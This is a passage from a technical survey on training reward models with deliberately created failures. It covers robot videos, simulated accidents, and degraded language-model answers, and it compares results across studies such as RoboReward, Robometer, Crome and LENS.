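*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by changing the instruction paired with a robot video. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which makes the video a partial success, or to clean the pot, which makes it a complete failure. It also cuts successful videos short. Each example gets a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and a vision-language model rejects examples whose score doesn't match the written criteria. This produced 54,135 examples without any new robot recordings.

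The researchers measured how much these examples helped by removing them from the training data of their smaller model:

| Training data | Mean error, whole test | Mean error, RoboArena attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any edited examples | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The edited examples greatly reduced the overall error, but not the error on RoboArena, the part of the test where robots failed on their own. Outside RoboArena, the same editing procedure had produced the failures in both the training and the test data. All three versions were also trained on real failures from RoboArena, so the comparison doesn't show how much editing would help a model trained without real failures.

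When used to train a real robot, the larger RoboReward model raised the success rate from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. With a person judging every attempt, the success rates were 75% and 90%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. The model was trained to give each video a single score, and its shortened training videos stop before anything goes wrong, which may explain these results.

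*Robometer* combines edited successes with real and simulated failures. Scoring each frame of a failed attempt sensibly takes a lot of work, so *Robometer* instead trains the model to prefer a success over a failure at the same task. It also trains the model to prefer a normal video over a rewound one. Only successful, rewound and wrong-task videos have target scores for individual frames. The model processes the same number of frames from each video, which prevents it from using length as a sign of quality.

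The developers added these ingredients one at a time and tested the results on unfamiliar real scenes and on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks:

| Training | Scores rise with time in successes (real scenes) | Ranking of attempts (real scenes) | Ranking of attempts (LIBERO-90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| With failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

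The rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, improved at every step, but the correlation with time hardly changed. A developer who looked only at successful videos would have missed almost all of the improvement.

On a real robot, training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training data included many videos with mismatched instructions. These high scores ended the attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

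### Simulating failures

A simulator can produce accidents that no successful recording contains. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, divide moving an object into five phases: reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. A planning program carries out the task, and the researchers interfere with one part of it:

| Outcome | What the program changes | Target score |
|---|---|---|
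| Collision | Plans the movement without avoiding obstacles | Rises until the impact, then falls |
| Miss | Shifts the grasp so that the gripper closes on air | Rises until the failed grasp, then falls |
| Fall | Adds random rotations while the robot carries the object | Rises until the object drops, then falls |
| Jitter | Adds small random errors to the joints at every step | Lower than for a smooth success |
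| Recovery | Lets the robot collide, then plans a clear path | Drops at the collision, then rises again |

An intervention doesn't always cause the intended failure. For example, a gripper that aims slightly to one side may still pick up the object. The program therefore checks the object's position and discards recordings in which the outcome doesn't match the label. It keeps a recording labeled as a miss only if the object hardly moved, and one labeled as a fall only if the robot first lifted the object clear of the table.

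The researchers combined about 12,500 of these recordings with 14,100 from other sources and trained a vision-language model to score each frame from 0 to 1. The model's mean error was 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without any failures.

The test recordings came from the same sources as the training data, so the low error partly reflects familiar scenes and scoring rules. On DROID, the only source of real-robot recordings, the error was 0.259. In another group's test, which used a different simulator and different rules for measuring progress, the error was 0.336, worse than RoboReward's 0.254.

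On a real robot, adding DenseReward's score to an existing training method raised success from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the improvements are two and three extra successes and could easily be due to chance.

The other group, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), collected failures from a robot policy's own attempts at tasks. For *RoboFailAtlas*, they ran a general-purpose policy called π0.5 on 85 simulated tasks and kept all 124,354 attempts, of which 85,969 failed. They labelled 29,500 attempts with the type of failure, using 36 categories, and whether the robot recovered. A language model drafted these labels and people checked some of them. In a quality check, the drafts agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

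Their progress score divides each task into phases and each phase into steps:

progress = average over phases of (completed steps that still hold / all steps in the phase)

If the robot has completed both steps of the first phase and one of the two steps in the second, its progress score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If it then drops the object, any steps this undoes no longer count, so the score falls. Waiting or trying again does not raise the score.

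Zhao and colleagues used the trained reward model to improve policies on five tasks. The policies initially succeeded in 38.0% of attempts, and in 40.8% after training on the simulator's own success signal. Training on a learned reward for progress and success instead gave 40.0%, no better than the simulator's signal. Also subtracting penalties for the types of failure that the model recognised raised success to 50.6%, so on these tasks recognising what went wrong helped more than measuring progress in finer detail.

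Video generators may eventually replace some of this simulation. *FailureGen* (2026) takes the movements from a recorded failure and generates a video of the same movements in a scene where the robot had succeeded. Adding these videos to real training videos helped a failure detector find 33 of 36 failures instead of 28. This result doesn't show whether generated failures would improve a reward model.

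### How staged failures differ from Boltzmann noise

Researchers choose how often each staged failure occurs, whereas the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's mistakes depends on the reward. DenseReward's simulated recordings include 2,603 misses, in which the gripper closes on air, and 2,303 successes. An observer who treated these as the free choices of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would conclude that a miss has a reward ln(2,603/2,303) = 0.12 higher than a success. The information about reward is in the labels, which record how far the robot got.

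Staged mistakes also differ in structure from Boltzmann noise, which affects each decision separately and rarely produces errors that lose much reward. A staged failure can consist of a competent approach, a firm grasp and then a drop at a chosen moment, however much reward the drop loses. Jitter is the only failure in DenseReward's list that resembles independent noise at every step.

Because each recording has a label, training does not require a value of β or any other theory of why the robot failed, which avoids the misspecification problems of the previous section. Ranking runs by noise level has the same advantage, but it labels a run by how much noise the researcher added, whereas these labels describe what the robot achieved.

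The researcher's assumptions now lie in the scoring rule. If the rule counts only completed steps, a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the plate gets the same score as one that doesn't. More staged failures would not correct this, because the same rule would score them. The reward model learns the researcher's definition of progress, which may leave out things the robot's owner cares about.

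### Four sources of failure on one robot

The methods so far differ in their tasks, models and tests, which makes it hard to tell which failures are worth collecting. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures using the same robot arm and five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring out a cup, and stacking cups.

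| Source | How the researchers made failures | Recordings per task | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | An operator moved the arm through a mistake, reset the objects and let the robot repeat it on camera | 5 | Takes the most time |
| Robot's own attempts | A general policy, π0, tried the task | 20 | Nobody controls which failures occur |
| Human video | A person did the task wrongly by hand | 20 | Shows a hand instead of a gripper |
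| Simulation | A program altered a successful demonstration | 30 | Looks and moves differently from reality |

The robot's own attempts took about half as long per recording as hand guiding. Human video required no robot, and simulated failures took almost no further effort once the researchers had built the scene. Each of the other three sources included one success per task.

To make a simulated failure, the program first moves the objects and adjusts the gripper's path to match:

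new gripper pose = new object pose × (old object pose)⁻¹ × old gripper pose

A pose combines position and orientation. If a cup moves 5 cm to the left without turning, the path to it also moves 5 cm to the left. The program then picks a stage of the task and applies one of seven operators:

- stop before the stage begins
- leave the gripper open
- bump into something
- make a movement too small
- halt while carrying the object
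- let go too early
- aim for the wrong place

It keeps the path before that stage and recalculates the rest. It then runs the altered demonstration in two simulators and accepts the demonstration only if the robot fails in both, gets the same credit in both, and leaves the scene stable. From the recordings that pass, it selects 29 per task that cover different kinds of failure and amounts of credit.

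The credit is automatic. Each task has roughly five milestones, such as touching the object, grasping it securely, lifting it, lining it up with the target and finishing. A recording that reaches k milestones in order gets

credit = 0.2 × k

A robot that lifts a cup and then lets go too early reaches three milestones and gets a credit of 0.6. A robot that pushes the cup into place without grasping it gets only 0.2, because milestones after a missed one don't count. People used the same scale to label the recordings from the other three sources.

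For each source, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on that source's failures and a shared set of successful demonstrations. The credit determined which of two failures the model should rank higher and what score it should give the last frame of each. The frames between the first and last had no target, so nobody had to decide how quickly progress was lost.

#### Results on the real robot

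The researchers then used the rewards to improve π0 on three of the tasks. π0 turns random noise into movements. The training method, DSRL, learns which noise to feed it and leaves π0 itself unchanged. The reward combined Robometer's score with a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task, in random order, and the tester did not know which reward the policy had been trained with.

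With the original Robometer, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with the lid, 35% with pouring and 5% with stacking cups, an average of 40%. With the fine-tuned versions, the average was between 60% and 73.3%, and hand-guided failures gave the best result.

Practising with the original Robometer made π0 much worse at stacking cups than it had been before any training, when it succeeded in 45% of trials. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. On a failed pouring attempt that deserved 0.4, the original model's score rose to 0.77 because the cup was moving in the right way.

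Over 60 trials per reward, the averages correspond to 24 successes for the original Robometer and 36 to 44 for the fine-tuned versions. The difference between 36 and 44 is too small to say which source is best. The gap between 24 and 36 is less likely to be due to chance, but the trials don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

The cup-stacking task also accounts for much of the original model's low average. On the other two tasks, that model averages 57.5%. The fine-tuned versions were trained on successful demonstrations of these tasks as well as failures. The study has no version fine-tuned on the successes alone, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks. The comparison is therefore better evidence that easily produced failures can compete with harder-to-produce ones than of how much failures add to successes.

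#### How many failures to collect

Training a robot for every variation would have taken too long, so the researchers also tested the reward models on 250 recorded attempts by two other policies, to which people had assigned credit. With five recordings per task from each source, hand-guided failures improved Robometer the most. Human video helped second most with ranking attempts, ahead of the robot's own attempts, even though it shows no robot.

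Putting the same failures into GVL's prompt made almost no difference. This is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that failure examples improved GVL, because the two studies differed in scoring and language model. Tian and colleagues' largest gains on difficult tasks came from scores for every frame, whereas Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave one score for each whole attempt. One study used GPT-4o and the other used the newer GPT-5.

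Collecting more failures helped only up to a point. Human video had about the same effect regardless of the amount. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task were as useful as five hand-guided recordings, but twenty attempts made Robometer perform worse than it did without fine-tuning. Simulated failures also helped up to ten per task, but 25 to 30 made the model worse than the original.

However, the number of training steps was always three times the number of recordings, so a model with three times as much data also trained for three times as long. Too much training on five tasks could make Robometer forget what it had learned from its million earlier recordings, even if the extra failures were useful. Training on different amounts of data for the same number of steps would help separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of longer training.

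The effect of realistic images also depended on the amount of data. With five simulated failures per task, plain grey objects worked as well as a detailed reconstruction of the real scene. With ten, the realistic version improved further, while the plain one fell below the original Robometer. The two versions used different simulators, so the difference may come from physics as well as appearance.

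#### Predicting which reward will work

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores on recorded attempts could help researchers choose a model before training a robot. They compared the scores with the robot's success rate for all 15 combinations of five rewards and three tasks. Success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well a model ranked attempts (p = 0.139) and 0.24 with how well it recognised successes (p = 0.391). With so few combinations, either correlation could be due to chance. The scores were enough to identify the worst case, the original Robometer on stacking cups, but not to reliably separate the better rewards.

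Lee and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of simulated robots. They compared versions of the model from different stages of training, including one with no training on the task, so the versions ranged from poor to good. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used the recorded attempts to choose the best version from each source before they trained the robot. This left mostly good rewards with similar scores, and small differences in score are a poor guide to success on a real robot.

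## Deliberately worse answers for language-model reward models

Developers of language models can also create preference pairs without asking anybody to compare answers. They keep an ordinary answer, deliberately produce a second one meant to be worse, and label the first as preferred. The label is wrong whenever the second answer turns out as good as the first. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a language model corrupted good answers, and a manual check found that this worked less well for creative writing than for mathematics and code, where a mistake is easier to define.

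### Answering a slightly different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gets the worse answer by changing the instruction. A language model first answers the user's instruction. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one well. Suppose the user wants a bread recipe without yeast, and the altered instruction asks for one without salt. The second answer may be an excellent recipe, but it contains yeast. Both answers can be well written, so a reward model has to compare each one with the user's request to tell which is better.

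The researchers used such pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads two answers, writes its reasoning and names the better one. They started with 20,582 reasoning instructions from real chatbot users. For each pair, the current judge produced 15 judgments, and the researchers kept one whose verdict matched the expected winner. If none matched, they dropped the pair, which removed some wrongly labeled pairs but also some difficult ones with correct labels. They then trained the judge on the judgments they had kept and repeated the process with the improved judge.

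RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs, measures how often a judge picks the better answer. All the judges below started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Altered instructions, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
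| Human labels, three rounds | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

The judge trained on altered instructions scored 88.3 overall, against 85.6 for the judge trained on human labels, but more rounds of training with human labels narrowed the gap to 1.3 points. The judge trained on altered instructions was much better at hard chat and clearly worse at reasoning, although all its instructions came from the reasoning category. Its agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

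Wang and colleagues also tried asking directly for a bad answer to the original instruction. That gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, reused the altered-instruction method for 17,000 chat pairs and added 5,000 mathematics pairs. They trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for naming the expected winner whichever answer came first. An earlier method, EvalPlanner, had used the same pairs with a different training algorithm, which helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the training. The table shows accuracy on PPE, a benchmark that contains both human preferences and questions with checkable answers:

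| Judge | Untrained | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 55.5 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| 70 billion parameters | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

The same pairs helped the smaller judge with one algorithm and slightly hurt it with the other. The larger J1 judge improved from 65.7 to 72.9 on checkable answers but only from 65.9 to 66.3 on human preferences. The smaller one improved on both.

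### Wrong solutions to problems with known answers

For a mathematics problem, a program can sample several solutions and pair one whose final answer is correct (the winner) with one whose final answer is wrong (the loser). If the problem asks for 15% of 80, a solution that ends in 12 beats one that misplaces the decimal point and ends in 1.2. Whitehouse and colleagues chose the losing solutions for their 5,000 mathematics pairs this way.

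The losing solution contains only mistakes that the language model made unprompted. However, the check covers only the last line, so a solution can pass by reaching the right number through a false step, and one with a single mistake at the end is labeled a loser just like one that makes no sense.

Wang and colleagues trained a judge on pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its RewardBench score rose from 75.4 to 79.3. Its reasoning score reached 83.0, compared with 81.6 for a judge trained using altered reasoning instructions, but its hard chat score did not improve.

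Rejected answers that are too obviously wrong soon contribute little to training. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the score difference d is σ(−d), which is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores but only about 0.05 when the preferred answer is 3 points ahead. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) therefore trains a language model to write wrong solutions that look plausible, and uses them to train three other models.

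### Changing one quality at a time

Altering an instruction changes many things about the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that tries to change only one. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while keeping the rest the same. For example, it might insert the wrong opening date into an otherwise correct answer about a bridge. The reward model is trained to score the original answer above a degraded version and below an upgraded one.

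Crome adds these pairs to an existing preference dataset, so it reduces but doesn't eliminate the need for labels. The researchers kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly or with low confidence.

Rewriting rarely changes just one thing, since a clearer answer is often longer too. Crome therefore also includes neutral pairs. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If the question is about bread, neither answer about the bridge is any use, and the longer one should not score higher. For a score difference d, the loss on a tie is

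tie loss = −½ × (log σ(d) + log σ(−d))

which is lowest, at 0.69, when d is 0, and rises to 1.13 when d is 2.

The next table gives RewardBench scores for Bradley-Terry reward models. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question:

| Base model | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
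| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

On the largest model, Crome scored 10.9 points higher than RRM on safety but 3.3 points lower on hard chat. A version of Crome that reads both answers together had a larger overall lead, 5.3 points, on the same base model. That lead shrank to 2.6 points when a weaker language model wrote the edits, so about half of it depended on the stronger model's edits.

### Pairs without any text

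*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, which makes new examples without writing any text. LENS starts with 1,000 labelled pairs and takes the language model's internal representation of each answer, which is a long list of numbers. A small network (a variational autoencoder) compresses each list, in practice to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little random noise to the compressed version and expands it again. The expanded list represents an answer that nobody has written, and it gets the same label as the original answer.

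LENS varies both the preferred and the rejected answers and relies on the original labels for the difference between them, whereas the other methods make an answer worse. Tao and colleagues prove that small noise and accurate reconstruction limit how far the gap in reward can shrink, so an answer that was clearly better keeps the higher reward.

The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers, then scored its choices with a stronger reward model. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, LENS raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20 with eight times the original data. The best method that generates text, with another reward model to rank the answers, reached 1.93. On a summarisation task, LENS scored 1.48 and text generation scored 1.23. LENS also cut the time to generate the data from 3.6 hours to 0.2 hours. But no person judged the chosen answers, so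 the result depends on how well the stronger reward model reflects quality.

The score depended on the variance of the noise. With four times the data, it was 1.96 at a variance of 0.01, 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1. Adding noise directly to the uncompressed representation barely helped at any of the data sizes tested.

### Learning to spot the edit

A reward model can fit manufactured pairs without learning anything about quality if the worse answers share a trace of how they were made. In the arithmetic experiment by Kim and colleagues, for instance, all the baseline answers contained the word "unknown", so a reward model could fit the pairs just by penalising that word. Edits can also leave subtler traces, such as a change of tone mid-paragraph.

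ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a vision-language model, cites several earlier studies as a reason to avoid inserted errors. In those studies, reward models learned the patterns that distinguish edited answers from originals and then generalised poorly. The developers did not test this themselves. Instead of inserting errors, they sampled several answers to questions with known solutions and ranked correct answers in the requested format first, wrong answers in that format second, and wrong answers in another format last.

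Crome's neutral pairs offer some protection. Suppose every degraded answer contains a certain phrase, and the reward model subtracts d points for that phrase whatever the question is. Without neutral pairs, the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as d grows. If each degraded pair is matched with one neutral pair, which puts the same two answers under an unrelated question, the total loss is lowest at d = ln 3 (about 1.1), where the reward model gives the answer without the phrase only a 75% probability of winning. A reward model that assesses how well an answer fits its question can reach a lower loss, because it can score the two answers far apart under the real question and equally under the unrelated one.

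However, a reward model that penalises the phrase only when the answer is on topic can do so too. Adding upgraded answers protects in a different way. Rewritten answers then win some pairs and lose others, so signs of rewriting alone no longer identify the loser, although signs that occur only in downgrades still do.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward models on reWordBench, which changes the wording or punctuation of answers, or adds irrelevant text, without changing their meaning. The version of Crome that reads both answers together did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Crome also did better with every type of neutral pair they tried than with none. These results suggest that Crome relies less on surface features in general, which makes it less likely that the model detects edits but doesn't rule it out. They did not test edit detection directly.

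LENS treats both answers in a pair the same way, so its noise can't show which one is the loser. But its training also pushes the compressed winners and losers apart. When the researchers made this push too strong, the reward models got worse. They suspect that winners and losers had become too easy to tell apart.

### Tests on mistakes that nobody inserted

A good test of the objection is to train on manufactured errors and evaluate on natural ones. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *OS-Oracle* for agents that operate computers. Their critic takes a screenshot, a task and a proposed action, such as a click, and classifies the action as correct or incorrect. To create wrong actions, they altered recordings of correct computer use. For example, a program changed recordings so that the agent typed before clicking on the text field, repeated a click, stopped before finishing the task,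 or clicked on the wrong button.

One critic was trained on manufactured errors and another on actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong, each with 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong actions. On a test of 738 actions that another model had proposed and people had checked, the critic trained on manufactured errors was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the one trained on GPT-4o's labels and 58.3% for the untrained model.

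The first difference is about 34 actions, and Wu and colleagues attribute it to mistakes in GPT-4o's labels. The gain over the untrained model is 13 actions, which could be due to chance. But with all 310,000 examples and an added stage of reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 68.0%, a gain of about 72 actions. A critic that had only learned to recognise the program's alterations would be unlikely to improve this much on actions the program did not alter.

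The comparison doesn't show that manufactured errors are better than real ones with reliable labels. *OSReward* (2026) uses real errors, deliberately collecting many failed attempts and filtering them with several judges. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same test.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for language models trained to notice and correct errors that a program had inserted into their reasoning. The models recognised inserted errors well, but their recognition and correction rates dropped sharply on errors they had made themselves, even though the inserted errors closely matched natural ones in kind and frequency. Training on realistic inserted errors may therefore not be enough to teach a model to handle natural ones. However, the study concerned models that correct their own work, and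 a reward model that compares two finished answers has an easier task.

Work from 2026 is also divided. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that wrong documents written by a language model contain artefacts, even after a single round of generation, that a search system can learn as a shortcut. By contrast, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write in the style of particular book reviewers and found that, for most methods, rejected reviews written by a language model worked about as well as real reviews by other people. It scored the results mainly by word overlap with reference texts, and a model might raise this score just by sounding less like a language model. Neither study trained a reward model on these examples, so they are only indirect evidence.

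Developers can check their own pairs for such shortcuts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark with manufactured pairs, paraphrased both answers and found that reward models still preferred the same ones. Paraphrasing should remove most wording cues, so a reward model that relied on them would have lost accuracy. *DynaCF* (2026) runs a related check during training. It changes a surface feature of the winning answer, such as shortening it if it is much longer than the losing one, and measures how much the score moves.

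### Sampling temperature is not 1/β

It is tempting to produce worse answers by raising the sampling temperature and to treat the result as a Boltzmann-rational demonstration with a low β. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and at temperature T it picks a token with probability

P(token | text so far) ∝ exp(z / T)

This has the same form as the softmax of Q-values with β = 1/T, but it uses z, which describes how likely the token is to come next, in place of Q*, which describes how good the finished answer can be.

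Suppose a model answers a question with a single token and, at T = 1, gives a popular wrong answer a probability of 70% and the correct answer 30%. At T = 2, these probabilities become about 60% and 40%, so raising the temperature makes the correct answer more common. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, by contrast, prefers the correct answer at every positive β, and raising its temperature can only make that answer less common. A researcher who assumed that the model's higher-temperature samples were worse would therefore rank the two temperatures in the wrong order.

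Longer answers add another problem, because temperature acts on each token separately. Take four equally good answers, one short and three long. The first token decides between the short answer and the long ones, and a later token decides which long answer it will be. At T = 1, the model gives each answer a probability of 25%:

| Temperature | Short answer | Each long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% |
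| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 37% | 21% |

The quality of the answers is the same throughout, yet changing the temperature changes which answer is most likely. In the earlier fork example, which has the same structure, changing β didn't change the most likely choice for either the Boltzmann-rational or the maximum-entropy demonstrator. The model matches the maximum-entropy demonstrator only at T = 1. So even when a model's scores are soft Q-values, changing the temperature doesn't produce the maximum-entropy policy for a different β.

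Temperature and 1/β do agree if the scores are already Q-values, up to a scale and a constant:

z(text so far, token) = c × Q*(text so far, token) + k(text so far)

Here c is a positive constant, and k may depend on the text so far but not on the next token. Because k cancels in the softmax, the result is a Boltzmann-rational policy with β = c/T. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. If the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 and the model's scores for the letters are 7, 6 and 5, then c is 1. Sampling at T = 1 gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, the same as for β = 1, and T = 0.5 corresponds to β = 2. There is no reason to expect such scores from training a model to predict text, because common answers are not necessarily good ones.

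A researcher who knows the reward can control β, for example by sampling many complete answers at a fixed temperature, scoring each with the reward, and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). With enough samples, the distribution of the chosen answer approximates the model's own distribution over answers multiplied by exp(β × reward). This is the reference-policy form described in the section on duplicate options.
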